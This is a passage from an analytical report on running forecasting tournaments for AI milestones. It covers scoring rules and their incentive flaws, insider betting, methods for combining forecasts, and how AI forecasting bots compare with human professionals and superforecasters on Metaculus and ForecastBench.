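where q is the probability given to the actual outcome. Someone who says 50% gets 0 and someone who is certain and right would get 100. A 70% forecast earns +49 if it is right and −74 if it is wrong. Metaculus accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, so the worst possible score is −897.

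The peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the question. It is 100 times the average difference between the forecaster's logarithmic score and each of the others'. If three people forecast 50%, 70% and 90% for an event that happens, their peer scores are −46, +4 and +42. The scores on a question always add up to zero.

Peer scores adjust for difficulty, because an easy question gives nobody much of an advantage. *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain's post explaining Metaculus's choices, gives the example of a forecaster with a total baseline score of 1,200 and a total peer score of 600. If the organisers add five questions so easy that everyone forecasts 99.9%, the baseline total rises to 1,700, although the forecaster has shown no extra skill. The peer total stays at 600.

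A question's difficulty matters most when people can choose which questions to answer. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that ranking people by average Brier score rewards them for avoiding uncertain questions. A forecaster with an average of 0.16 should skip any question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly, because their expected score on it would be worse than 0.16. Organisers can prevent this by requiring everyone to answer every question, or by summing peer scores and counting a skipped question as zero.

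Adding up peer scores also tempts forecasters to copy the crowd. The crowd's forecast is better than most individuals', so a copier usually gets a positive score without doing any work. Metaculus therefore hides the crowd's forecast for a period after a question opens. Forecasters could also cheat by making bad forecasts from several fake accounts, which would raise the peer score of their real one.

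### Which moment counts

Forecasters can change their minds while a question is open, so organisers have to decide which forecasts to score. The Metaculus FAQ gives the example of a question that is open for five days and resolves yes. A forecaster enters on day two with 40%, moves to 70% on day three and to 80% on day five. The baseline scores for the five days are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, averaging +27. The forecaster would have scored −32 if only day two counted and +68 if only the last day did.

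Averaging scores over time rewards people who start early and keep up with the news, which makes it hard to tell judgement from diligence. Scoring forecasts at a single moment gives everyone the same information. The blog Astral Codex Ten does this in the contest it runs with Metaculus. According to its *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, a snapshot of everyone's forecasts on 17 January decides who gets the $10,000 in prizes, and later changes don't count. A snapshot seems better for testing how well people forecast a year ahead. It would have helped in AI Digest's 2025 survey, where some people entered before the o3 announcement and others after it.

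Averages over time go wrong if a question can end early. Take the question of whether an event will happen within a year, and suppose it has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks and otherwise won't happen at all. If the organisers average each person's Brier score over the time the question was actually open, the first two weeks count for everything if the event happens, but for only 2/52 of the total if it doesn't. Someone who reports x for those two weeks and 0% afterwards has an expected score of

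0.1 × (1 − x)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × x².

This is lowest when x = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.0346) = 74%, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 74%. Sempere and Lawsen found that Good Judgment Open, the public website from which the company Good Judgment recruits superforecasters, used a rule with this flaw. Dividing by the question's planned length fixes it, because the first two weeks then count for 2/52 whether or not the question resolves early. Metaculus does this by giving everyone a score of zero for the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date.

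The flaw also affected the IARPA tournament. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had reported the problem to IARPA at the time, but that other participants had voted against fixing it. Sempere and Lawsen estimate that exploiting the flaw could have given a team an advantage of perhaps 10% to 20%. They think Good Judgment would have won anyway, because its reported lead over the other research teams was at least 35%.

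Questions that can only resolve early as yes also distort a leaderboard while a tournament is running. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions about whether something will happen within ten years, each with a true chance of 20%. After one year, about two will have resolved, both as yes. Someone who said 50% to everything will be ahead of someone who correctly said 20%, and will probably stay ahead for years. Once all the questions have resolved, the person who said 20% will lead, with an average Brier score of about 0.16 against 0.25. Many questions about AI ask whether a milestone will arrive by some date, so their early leaderboards favour people who expect rapid progress, whether or not they are right. Organisers can avoid this by leaving each question off the leaderboard until its scheduled closing date.

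### How many questions it takes

Suppose every event in a tournament has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. By the identity above, the better forecaster's expected advantage is (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01 per question. But on any one question, they gain 0.07 on their rival if the event happens and lose 0.13 if it doesn't. The standard deviation of the difference is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.0917, about nine times the expected advantage.

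After n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.0917/√n. For the expected advantage to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, the tournament needs

n = (1.96 × 0.0917 / 0.01)² ≈ 320 questions.

Even then, the better forecaster will be behind about one time in 40. With 20 questions, they will be ahead 61% of the time, tied 16% of the time and behind 23% of the time. Larger differences take fewer questions to detect. If the weaker forecaster always said 50%, about 80 questions would be enough.

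Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions with a range of true probabilities. Forecasters who were typically off by 10 percentage points beat those off by 15 points 78% of the time, and beat those off by 20 points 92% of the time. Mellers and colleagues found that about 15 questions per person were enough to separate good forecasters from bad ones in the IARPA tournament, but they compared the average of the 100 best with the average of the 100 worst, and much of the luck cancels out in groups that large. Organisers need far more questions to rank two particular people than to learn that skill exists.

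These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but AI benchmark scores tend to rise together. If the correlation between each pair of questions is ρ, then n questions carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The correlation here is between the differences in the two forecasters' scores. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.3, the result is 20/6.7, or about three. Adding questions hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 in this case.

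In practice, nobody knows the exact correlations. Metaculus uses a rule of thumb for groups of logically related questions, such as whether a number will exceed 0, 1 or 2. Each question in a group of N gets a weight of

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1).

Three related questions get a weight of 0.5 each, so together they count as 1.5 questions. Twenty related questions would count as about 4.2, roughly what the formula above gives for a correlation of 0.2. When Metaculus repeats a question, it gives the second version a weight of one half and the third a weight of one third. Its staff use their judgement to weight questions that are merely similar, as most questions on AI benchmarks are.

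These weights can change the rankings a lot. When Metaculus applied them to its 2024 contest between AI systems, one system rose from 13th to 6th, partly because three of its worst forecasts were all about geomagnetic storms. Another, which had answered more than 100 questions, fell from 18th to 36th. Metaculus takes this as a sign that luck still plays a large part after 100 questions. A list of 11 questions, like AI Digest's for 2025, is too short to distinguish reliably between people with similar scores near the top.

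### Why winners exaggerate

Luck is a problem for prizes even if everyone is honest. Aldous simulated a tournament with 100 questions and 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The best contestants all made nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same score, while a few of the many less accurate contestants happened to make errors in the right direction. When Aldous raised the smallest typical error to 15 points, the best contestants won more often, but the winner was still often not one of the very best. The simulation assumes that contestants make independent errors, which Aldous considers unrealistic because people who read the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction.

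Contestants can also improve their odds of such luck by exaggerating. For example, you and ten rivals might enter a contest with one question and one prize, all believing that an event has a 60% chance. If everyone says 60%, you tie and have a one-in-eleven chance of the prize, or about 9%. If you alone say 100%, you have the best score whenever the event happens, so you have a 60% chance of winning. Saying 61% would work just as well against honest rivals, but if they exaggerate too, you have to exaggerate more than they do.

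Contestants do this in real competitions. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball results. Landgraf modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then looked for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish.

Adding questions reduces the temptation to misreport but doesn't remove it. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with five numeric questions, in which a forecaster who knew the true probabilities competed against 30 others. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when honest, and 17.3% of the time after deliberately misstating their uncertainty on two questions. In another simulation, with 30 questions and 100 participants, forecasters whose central estimates were slightly off each had about a 15% chance of reaching the top five, compared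 with about 10% for the forecaster who knew the true probabilities.

The same incentive exists without any money. A place in the top 2% on Good Judgment Open could earn someone the title of superforecaster, which is good for a career. Forecasters trying to reach that threshold have a reason to take risks that they wouldn't have if they were only trying to be accurate.

### Lotteries and other remedies

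Organisers could avoid the problem by paying every forecaster according to their score. Witkowski and colleagues explain that few do because one large prize attracts more publicity than many small payments and is easier to administer. They also prove that a single-prize contest can make honesty the strictly best choice only if it picks the winner partly at random. Without that randomness, the rivals' forecasts and the outcome determine whether a given report wins, so many different reports have exactly the same chance of winning, as 61% and 100% do in the example.

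Their solution is a lottery called ELF, in which more accurate forecasters have better odds. With n forecasters and one question, each person's chance of winning is

(1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others),

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. With ten honest rivals who all say 60%, you again have a 9.1% chance if you are honest. If you say 100%, your chance is 10.5% if the event happens and 3.3% if it doesn't. On average that is 7.6%, so exaggerating no longer pays. For several questions, ELF averages each person's chances across all of them, and honesty remains the best policy even if the questions are closely related.

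The drawback is that luck mostly decides who wins the prize. In a contest with n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so with 300 people even a perfect forecaster would win less than 1% of the time. ELF also can't use the logarithmic score, because that score's penalties have no limit.

A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to the person who wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But in a contest between the 70% and 60% forecasters described earlier, the better one would win each lottery only 50.5% of the time. I-ELF would need about 38,000 questions to pick the better one as reliably as comparing their scores would with 320. I-ELF also guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe that the questions are unrelated. Benchmark questions are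 related, so of the two methods only ELF would suit a typical AI tournament, and winning it would be weak evidence of being the best forecaster.

Metaculus adopted a compromise in March 2024. Its previous prize formula was so steep that in some tournaments one person won more than 90% of the money. Under the simpler new rule, which Sylvain describes in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, Metaculus adds up each person's peer scores, ignores anyone with a negative total, and divides the money in proportion to the squares of the remaining totals. In Sylvain's example, five people compete for $1,000 over 30 questions. One who averages +40 gets $762, an equally good forecaster who joins halfway through gets $190, and one who averages +10 gets $48. The other two have negative totals and get nothing.

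When Metaculus applied the new rule to past tournaments, the top forecaster's average share fell from 41% to 21%, and the top ten's combined share rose from 61% to 73%. Metaculus has also begun weighting questions in its tournament rankings so that a group of related questions counts for less.

Squaring the totals still rewards people for taking risks. In the contest with ten honest rivals, someone who exaggerated would be the only person with a positive peer score if the event happened, and so would win all the money. Metaculus describes its rule as essentially rewarding honesty only in tournaments with enough independent questions, a condition AI tournaments have trouble meeting. For a small panel of recruited forecasters, paying each person by score would be safer, since organisers don't need a large prize to attract people they have already hired.

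Distant deadlines can give forecasters an incentive to misstate probabilities, and no scoring formula can fix this. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster's comment on whether the US government would sue a large technology company within four years. A yes could come soon and earn many points, while a no would take years, by which time the forecaster expected not to care about the score. Someone who thinks this way will give too high a probability, even under a rule that would reward honesty if they valued points equally whenever they arrived.

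### Why forecasters keep information to themselves

When forecasters compete, anyone who shares a useful fact helps their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen found that one of Metaculus's ten highest-ranked forecasters commented on 60% of the questions they answered, while the other nine commented on 0.7% to 21% of theirs. A top-ten forecaster reported commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after "realizing that it's better for me not to share". Metaculus's Forecasting AI Progress tournament required participants to publish at least three comments in its later rounds.

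This silence makes a tournament less useful to anyone who has to act on its forecasts. A policymaker who sees a 40% chance of some dangerous capability will want to know the forecasters' reasoning, but a required comment from someone trying to win may not reveal much. Competition can also reward false information. Sempere and Lawsen describe a suspicious 2017 poll that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead in a US Senate race. On the prediction market PredictIt, the price of a bet on the sitting senator then fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. Someone who knew the poll was fake could have profited from the fall.

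One remedy is to score people as a group, so that everyone benefits when a member shares something useful. The Good Judgment Project's teams worked similarly. Sempere and Lawsen also propose paying each person for both their own accuracy and the accuracy of the combined forecast. The organisers would have to pay these rewards directly, because dividing a fixed sum would make the forecasters rivals again. The total cost would then depend on how well everyone did, which makes it hard to persuade funders to support the scheme.

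### People who already know the answer

Employees of AI companies, and the outsiders who test models for them, often know a benchmark score before the public does. One participant in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT skipped the question on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the model's release. When they mentioned this in a discussion of Steinhardt's 2023 review of the results, one reader said that prediction markets should encourage insiders to trade because their knowledge makes the forecasts more accurate. Another replied that people who have promised to keep a company's secrets have no right to use them, and that doing so harms the company rather than the market.

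The case for using inside knowledge is weaker in a tournament than in a market. An insider's forecast may improve the combined forecast on one question, but their score doesn't show how well they would predict the next model, or AI in 2030. Insiders therefore make the rankings worse if the purpose is to find people with good judgement.

Real-money markets have made the temptation much greater. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, including Polymarket, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades. In its coverage of the case, The Information noted that bets on AI products had become common on Polymarket and Kalshi, two large prediction markets.

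There may have been other cases of insider betting. The financial data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious bets on OpenAI-related events since 2023, made from 60 accounts, as Particle.news reports in *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Use of Confidential Data on Prediction Markets*. Thirteen new accounts had bet a total of $309,486 before OpenAI launched its ChatGPT browser. This pattern suggests that the account holders had inside information, but doesn't prove it.

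In May 2026, US authorities arrested a Google security engineer for allegedly using inside information to bet on what people were searching for on Google. This is the largest known case of its kind at an AI company, though the bets were not on AI. ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026) puts the winnings at more than $1 million, and Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* at over $1.2 million. The engineer's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). Law360 calls the allegations novel, so it is not yet clear how courts will treat this kind of trading.

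Markets themselves can also punish insiders. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi suspended a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast for two years and fined him $20,000 after he bet about $4,000 on markets about MrBeast's videos with almost perfect success. An employee of an AI company who made only one or two well-timed bets would be harder to catch, because a short run of successes could easily be luck.

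Some employees could also influence the outcome. If a question is about the best score published by 31 December, someone who can delay a model's release by a week may be able to decide how the question resolves. Honest traders can't tell whether a sudden jump in price comes from an insider, a rumour or one overconfident gambler. A jump that does come from an insider may reveal a launch a few days early, which is little help to a government planning a year ahead.

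A tournament could ask participants to declare any inside knowledge and leave the forecasts it affects out of the rankings and the combined forecast. Organisers would have to rely mostly on participants' honesty, as they did with the one who sat out the MMLU question, which is easier when the prizes are small.

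## How are many forecasts combined, and what do AI forecasters add?

Suppose five people forecast whether AI will reach some milestone by the end of next year, and they answer 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 90%. The median, or middle answer, is 20%, and the mean is 33%. A less familiar method, averaging the log odds, gives 28%. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20% becomes 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The natural logarithms of the five odds are −2.94, −2.20, −1.39, −0.41 and 2.20, which average −0.95. Converting that back into a probability gives 1/(1 + e^0.95) = 28%.

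The methods differ most when somebody is nearly certain:

| Forecasts | Median | Mean | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 90% | 20% | 33% | 28% |
| 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 99.9% | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 90% | 20% | 32% | 15% |

A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, while 99.9% means 999 to 1, so one very confident person can move the log-odds average a long way. This improves the combined forecast if the person has seen an unreleased model and worsens it if they have misread the question. The median stays at 20% in every row. One person's error has little effect on it, but neither does knowledge that only one person has.

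Unless everyone agrees, the mean forecast always gets a better Brier score than the individuals do on average. If the milestone is reached, the five people's scores, counting one squared error each, average 0.5445, and the mean forecast of 33% scores 0.4489. If it isn't reached, the figures are 0.2045 and 0.1089. The gap is 0.0956 in both cases because it equals the variance of the five forecasts, which is above zero whenever people disagree. The median can score worse than the individuals' average, as it does here if the milestone is reached, with a score of 0.64.

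The choice between mean and median rarely matters for economic forecasts. The Philadelphia Fed's *Battle of the Forecasts* (2021) compared the two in its survey of professional forecasters and generally found no significant difference in accuracy. But people forecasting AI sometimes disagree as much as these five people do, which is rare among economists forecasting next quarter's unemployment.

### Pushing the average away from 50%

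An average can be too cautious even when every forecaster is sensible. Suppose three forecasters start at 50%, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that justifies going to 70%, which multiplies the odds by 7/3. Someone with all three pieces would reach odds of (7/3)³ = 12.7, or 93%. But each forecaster says 70%, so their median, mean and log-odds average are all 70%.

Extremising corrects for this by multiplying the average log odds by a number above 1, which here should be 3. But if the three people had all read the same report, they would have only one piece of evidence between them. The right answer would then be 70%, and multiplying by 3 would make the forecast overconfident.

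Real crowds are somewhere between these cases, so organisers have to estimate the multiplier from past questions. Prieto did something similar for 23 yes-or-no questions on AI progress that Metaculus asked in late 2019 and early 2020. The results imply that a multiplier of about 2 would have fitted best, but with so few questions, anything from 1 to 7 was plausible. In the example with five forecasters, a multiplier of 1 leaves the forecast at 28%, and 2 lowers it to 13%.

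Pushing a forecast away from 50% can also move it in the wrong direction. Suppose similar milestones have been reached 10% of the time, and three people with independent evidence each raise their forecast from 10% to 20%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 2.25, so together they justify a forecast of 56%. But multiplying the log odds of 20% by 3 gives 1.5%, because the formula lowers any forecast below 50%, even one that the evidence has raised. The forecast should be pushed away from the base rate instead, but nobody knows the base rate for a new kind of AI milestone.

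People who forecast AI also tend to read the same announcements and leaderboards, which is a reason to extremise little or not at all. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a mathematical olympiad gold medal by 2025, which it did. Extremising by doubling the log odds would have lowered that forecast to about 0.06%.

### Giving some forecasts more weight

Forecasts go out of date, so an organiser might give older ones less weight. For example, if the people who said 5% and 10% answered before a strong new model came out, giving each of their forecasts a quarter of the normal weight would raise the median of the five from 20% to 40% and the mean from 33% to 44%. AI Digest's 2025 survey could have used such a rule, since about a third of its entrants answered before OpenAI announced o3. However, the rule gives more weight to someone who repeats an old opinion today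 than to someone who thought hard about the question last month.

Organisers can also give more weight to people with good records. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, the Good Judgment Project developed methods that relied more on its superforecasters but still used the rest of the crowd. If the person who said 90% has the best record and is given triple weight, the mean in the example becomes 49%. That is a big change to base on 11 related questions, because a good record on so few may be mostly luck. When records are short, it is safer to keep the weights close to equal.

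### Combining ranges

For numeric questions, organisers have to decide how to combine forecasters' uncertainty as well as their central estimates. For example, two forecasters might each predict the best score on a benchmark with a bell-shaped curve. Both curves have a standard deviation of 5 points, but one is centred on 40 and the other on 60.

One method averages the probabilities that the two people give to each score. The result has two humps, with an 80% chance that the score will be between 36 and 64. The other averages quantiles, taking the midpoint of the two 10th percentiles, of the two medians, and so on. This gives a single bell-shaped curve centred on 50, with an 80% range of 44 to 56.

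| | 80% range | Chance of 45 to 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster alone | 34 to 46, or 54 to 66 | 16% |
| Averaging probabilities | 36 to 64 | 16% |
| Averaging quantiles | 44 to 56 | 68% |

Averaging probabilities widens the combined forecast when forecasters disagree, whereas averaging quantiles keeps it about as wide as a typical individual's forecast, however much they disagree. In this example, averaging quantiles also assigns a 68% probability to a range that both forecasters thought unlikely.

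Which way of combining forecasts is better depends on why the forecasters disagree. If both are extending the same trend and one has drawn the line a bit high, the truth may well be in the middle. If one thinks a new training method will work and the other thinks it will fail, the score will probably end up near 40 or near 60. The second kind of disagreement is common in AI, and AI forecasts have often given ranges that were too narrow, so averaging probabilities seems the better default for milestones.

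### What platforms, panels and markets do

According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, Metaculus combines forecasts by taking the median for yes-or-no questions and averaging the probabilities for numeric ones. Metaculus also gives more weight to recent answers in the Community Prediction, the combined forecast it displays.

LEAP's main figures are medians within each group, such as the median expert's central estimate. Its ranges are closer to averaged quantiles, so they show a typical expert's uncertainty rather than the spread of opinion across the panel. For example, 9% is the typical expert's 25th percentile for the share of work hours that AI will assist in 2030. Measuring how much experts disagree requires their individual answers.

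A prediction market gives more weight to traders who have more money. Suppose the five forecasters become traders with $100 each, and each bets the amount that would make their money grow fastest in the long run if their forecast is right, a rule known as Kelly betting. The price at which their bets balance is the mean of their forecasts, 33%. If the trader who believes 90% has $1,000, the price is 70%. Traders who are often right grow richer, so the market weights them by track record on later questions without anyone designing a formula. But real traders don't follow the Kelly rule exactly, and they also bring money from outside the market, so a high price may mean that one rich trader is confident.

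### What a bigger crowd can't fix

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that taking the median of XPT forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individual participants. If accuracy follows a bell curve, that is like moving from the 50th percentile of forecasters to the 84th. The figure comes from 38 resolved questions on AI and other subjects, including renewable energy and nuclear weapons, so it doesn't measure how much combining forecasts helps on AI milestones specifically. The median forecasts still failed to beat a simple formula that extended existing trends.

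Adding people to a crowd that is already fairly large may not improve its accuracy. In the AI progress tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus, Prieto found no correlation between the accuracy of the combined forecast and the number of people who had answered. This may be because most of the benefit comes from the first few dozen people, and every question had between 25 and 100. A larger Metaculus analysis found that forecasts were more accurate on questions with more forecasters, but Prieto thinks time probably explains this, because the longer a question stays open, the more people answer it and the more information they have.

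A little arithmetic shows why numbers stop helping. Suppose each person's forecast of a benchmark score is too low by 10 points for a reason everyone shares, such as not expecting a new training method. On top of that, each makes a personal error with a standard deviation of 20 points. The typical error of the average of n forecasts is

√(10² + 20²/n).

Suppose all forecasters share an error of 10 points, and each also has an independent personal error with a standard deviation of 20 points. The root-mean-square error of their average forecast is 22.4 points for one person, 10.8 for 25 people, 10.2 for 100 and still about 10 for a million. Averaging cancels out personal errors in opposite directions, but an error that everyone makes in the same direction remains. In Steinhardt's contest, the crowd's forecast for MATH in 2022 was almost 38 points too low, and adding more forecasters who thought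 the same way would not have helped.

Shared errors may be hard to notice in overall results. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes a 2026 analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. Errors on one subject can offset errors on another, so a platform that is well calibrated overall may still be biased in its forecasts on AI.

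To reduce a shared error, organisers need forecasters who are wrong for different reasons. AI systems could fill this role if they are accurate enough and don't just repeat what people have already said.

### Bots against professionals

Since 2024, Metaculus has compared the best AI forecasting bots with its Pro Forecasters, people it selects for their records on the site. A bot is a program that looks up information about a question, gets a forecast from one or more language models and submits the result without human help. The contest, formerly the AI Forecasting Benchmark, is now called FutureEval.

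*FutureEval Spring Results* describes the round that ran from January to April 2026. The round had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, of which a little over half were yes-or-no, about a third numeric and the rest multiple choice. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Metaculus released a question every two hours, and the bots had 90 minutes to answer.

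Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, but the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts or discussion. To avoid selecting the bot team on the same questions used to judge it, Metaculus picked the ten bots with the best total scores on the other questions. It then combined each team's forecasts as described above and gave the bot team a peer score that compared it only with the Pros. If the bots forecast 60%, the Pros forecast 70% and the event happens, the bots score −15. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well.

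| Round | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its range follows from the reported p-value of 0.935. In mid-2025, the Pros' probabilities for what happened were about 22% higher than the bots' on average (e^0.20 = 1.22). A year later, the difference was about 0.3%. The later result is a statistical tie, but it doesn't prove that the teams are equal, because the range allows either team a lead of about 6 points.

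Individual rankings show a similar pattern, though luck affects them more. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros did better than every bot, and in the summer four did. The Pros won 64% of the spring questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots did slightly better on numeric questions, though there were only 27 of these. When the answer had to be a whole number, some bot makers put all their probability on whole numbers, which a person drawing a smooth curve on the website can't do. This improved their scores without their knowing anything more about the answer. Metaculus now changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem.

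The contest also gives unusually clear evidence about how many forecasters to combine. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten scored about −2. Scores then worsened as teams grew to about 50 members. In the summer, the top ten bots scored −0.26, while all 274 combined scored −12.08. The median of all 274 forecasts depends mostly on the bots outside the top ten, which were less accurate. Choosing forecasters by track record can therefore matter more than having many of them, at least when about 200 earlier questions are available to judge them by.

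### Other tests of AI forecasters

AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and bots. In the spring 2026 contest, which had about fifty questions, people took the first two places and an AI came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026). By 20 August a bot was leading the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. When the summer contest ended in September, an AI had won for the first time and another had come second (AFP, 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). Fifty questions are too few to show that the winner is the best forecaster, but luck is a less likely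 explanation when several AI systems finish near the top of the same contest.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main test of AI models against superforecasters. Half of its questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. A program generates the other half from databases, such as whether a share price will be higher on a certain date. On ForecastBench's scale, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI. When the benchmark began, the best models did only about as well as the median member of the public, according to *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024). A later update from the Forecasting Research Institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, extrapolated the trend and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026.

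Parity seems to have come a little sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. As of 11 August, Cassi's system scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6 (Dominus, 2026, in *The Copier Line*).

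This comparison is weaker than the one with Metaculus's Pros. The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. The AI systems have answered different, more recent questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

Forecasters on ForecastBench also see a recent market price for each market question. Dominus calculated that anyone who submitted that price as their forecast would score about 71. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse. None was clearly better once Dominus allowed for the number of entries tested, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The institute's own simple models scored 68.1 when they saw the price. Without it they scored 51.5, barely better than answering 50% every time. Those models had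 no access to news, so the gap would probably be smaller for a bot that can search the web. Still, a high score on market questions is poor evidence that an AI could forecast a new milestone that nobody has bet on yet. The contest with the Pros is better evidence, because the bots couldn't copy the Pros' forecasts.

Some earlier claims that AI had matched the best humans relied on backtesting, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, explains that this is risky because search engines can return articles written after the event and a model can't reliably ignore what it learned in training. In one such study, an AI system beat the human crowd on 177 old Metaculus questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. However, the researchers had used a formula to correct the AI's overconfidence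 or underconfidence, but not the crowd's. Before the correction, the AI scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd.

### What AI forecasters could do for milestone tournaments

The obvious benefit of AI forecasters is their low cost. In an autumn 2025 survey of bot makers, those who finished near the top spent about $1.40 per question. At that price, an organiser could forecast 100 milestones every week for a year for about $7,300. A team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks to answer a single set of questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Metaculus already runs major AI models on most of its open questions (Metaculus, *FutureEval*), so frequent forecasts on many subjects are practical now.

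Frequent forecasts would show how much each new model release changes expectations. AI systems could also supply the estimates that experts were reluctant to make for conditional trees, perhaps thousands in a day. It is still unknown whether those estimates would be any good, and Alexander lists conditional questions among the unusual kinds on which AI forecasters still need testing.

It isn't clear how well AI systems forecast AI progress either. AI was one of 17 subjects in the spring FutureEval round, but *FutureEval Spring Results* doesn't give a separate score for it. Such a score might have been too imprecise to be useful. If ten of the 99 questions shared with the Pros had been about AI, the uncertainty would have been roughly three times as large as for all 99, or about 11 points in either direction. The questions also resolved within months, whereas intermediate milestones are often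 a year or two away.

Success on other subjects may not carry over to AI milestones. Prieto found that Metaculus's human crowd did worse in the AI progress tournament than on the site's numeric questions in general. Language models' forecasts also become less accurate as their training data gets older. Searching the news reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. It could be particularly serious for AI milestones, because scores on some benchmarks may have doubled in the year since a model was trained.

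### When the forecasters are nearly the same model

Many bots rely on the same few models. The ten highest-placed independent bot makers who answered a survey after the spring round all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in making their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. If these models are wrong about how quickly companies will adopt AI, all ten bots' forecasts may share the error.

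The formula for related questions also applies to related forecasters. If the correlation between the errors of any two bots is 0.6, ten bots carry as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6) = 1.6 independent ones, and a thousand carry as much as 1.7. Asking the same model five times and averaging the answers, as Metaculus's own bots do, removes some random variation but does not remove the model's consistent errors.

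*AI forecasting in 2026* recommends combining three to seven forecasts from different families of models. The maker of the best open-source bot in the spring round added xAI's Grok because its forecasts were less correlated with the others'. The company Mantic tested a combination of Gemini, GPT-5, Grok and a model it had trained itself. Different companies' models are still trained on much of the same text, so their forecasts can't be completely independent.

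Human and AI forecasts aren't independent of each other either. The Pros can use language models in their research, and in an experiment with 991 people, an AI assistant improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. An AI system may also be repeating a market price. Dominus found 77 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench that had a correlation above 0.95 with the market, although this doesn't prove that the systems copied it. If a market price implies 36%, an AI forecasts 35% and a superforecaster who consulted both forecasts 36%, a policymaker has much less evidence than three independent forecasts would provide. Organizers who want to use AI to correct human errors should collect some human forecasts before people see any AI forecast, and some AI forecasts made without market prices.

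A model may also have to forecast the progress of the company that made it. This already happened in the spring round, where one question was about OpenAI's plans to go public and many of the leading bots used OpenAI's models. Press releases in the training data could have made a model optimistic about its maker, or the maker could have trained it to be cautious when discussing the company. Either would bias forecasts unintentionally. A company would also have a motive to influence the forecasts if it expected governments to act on them.

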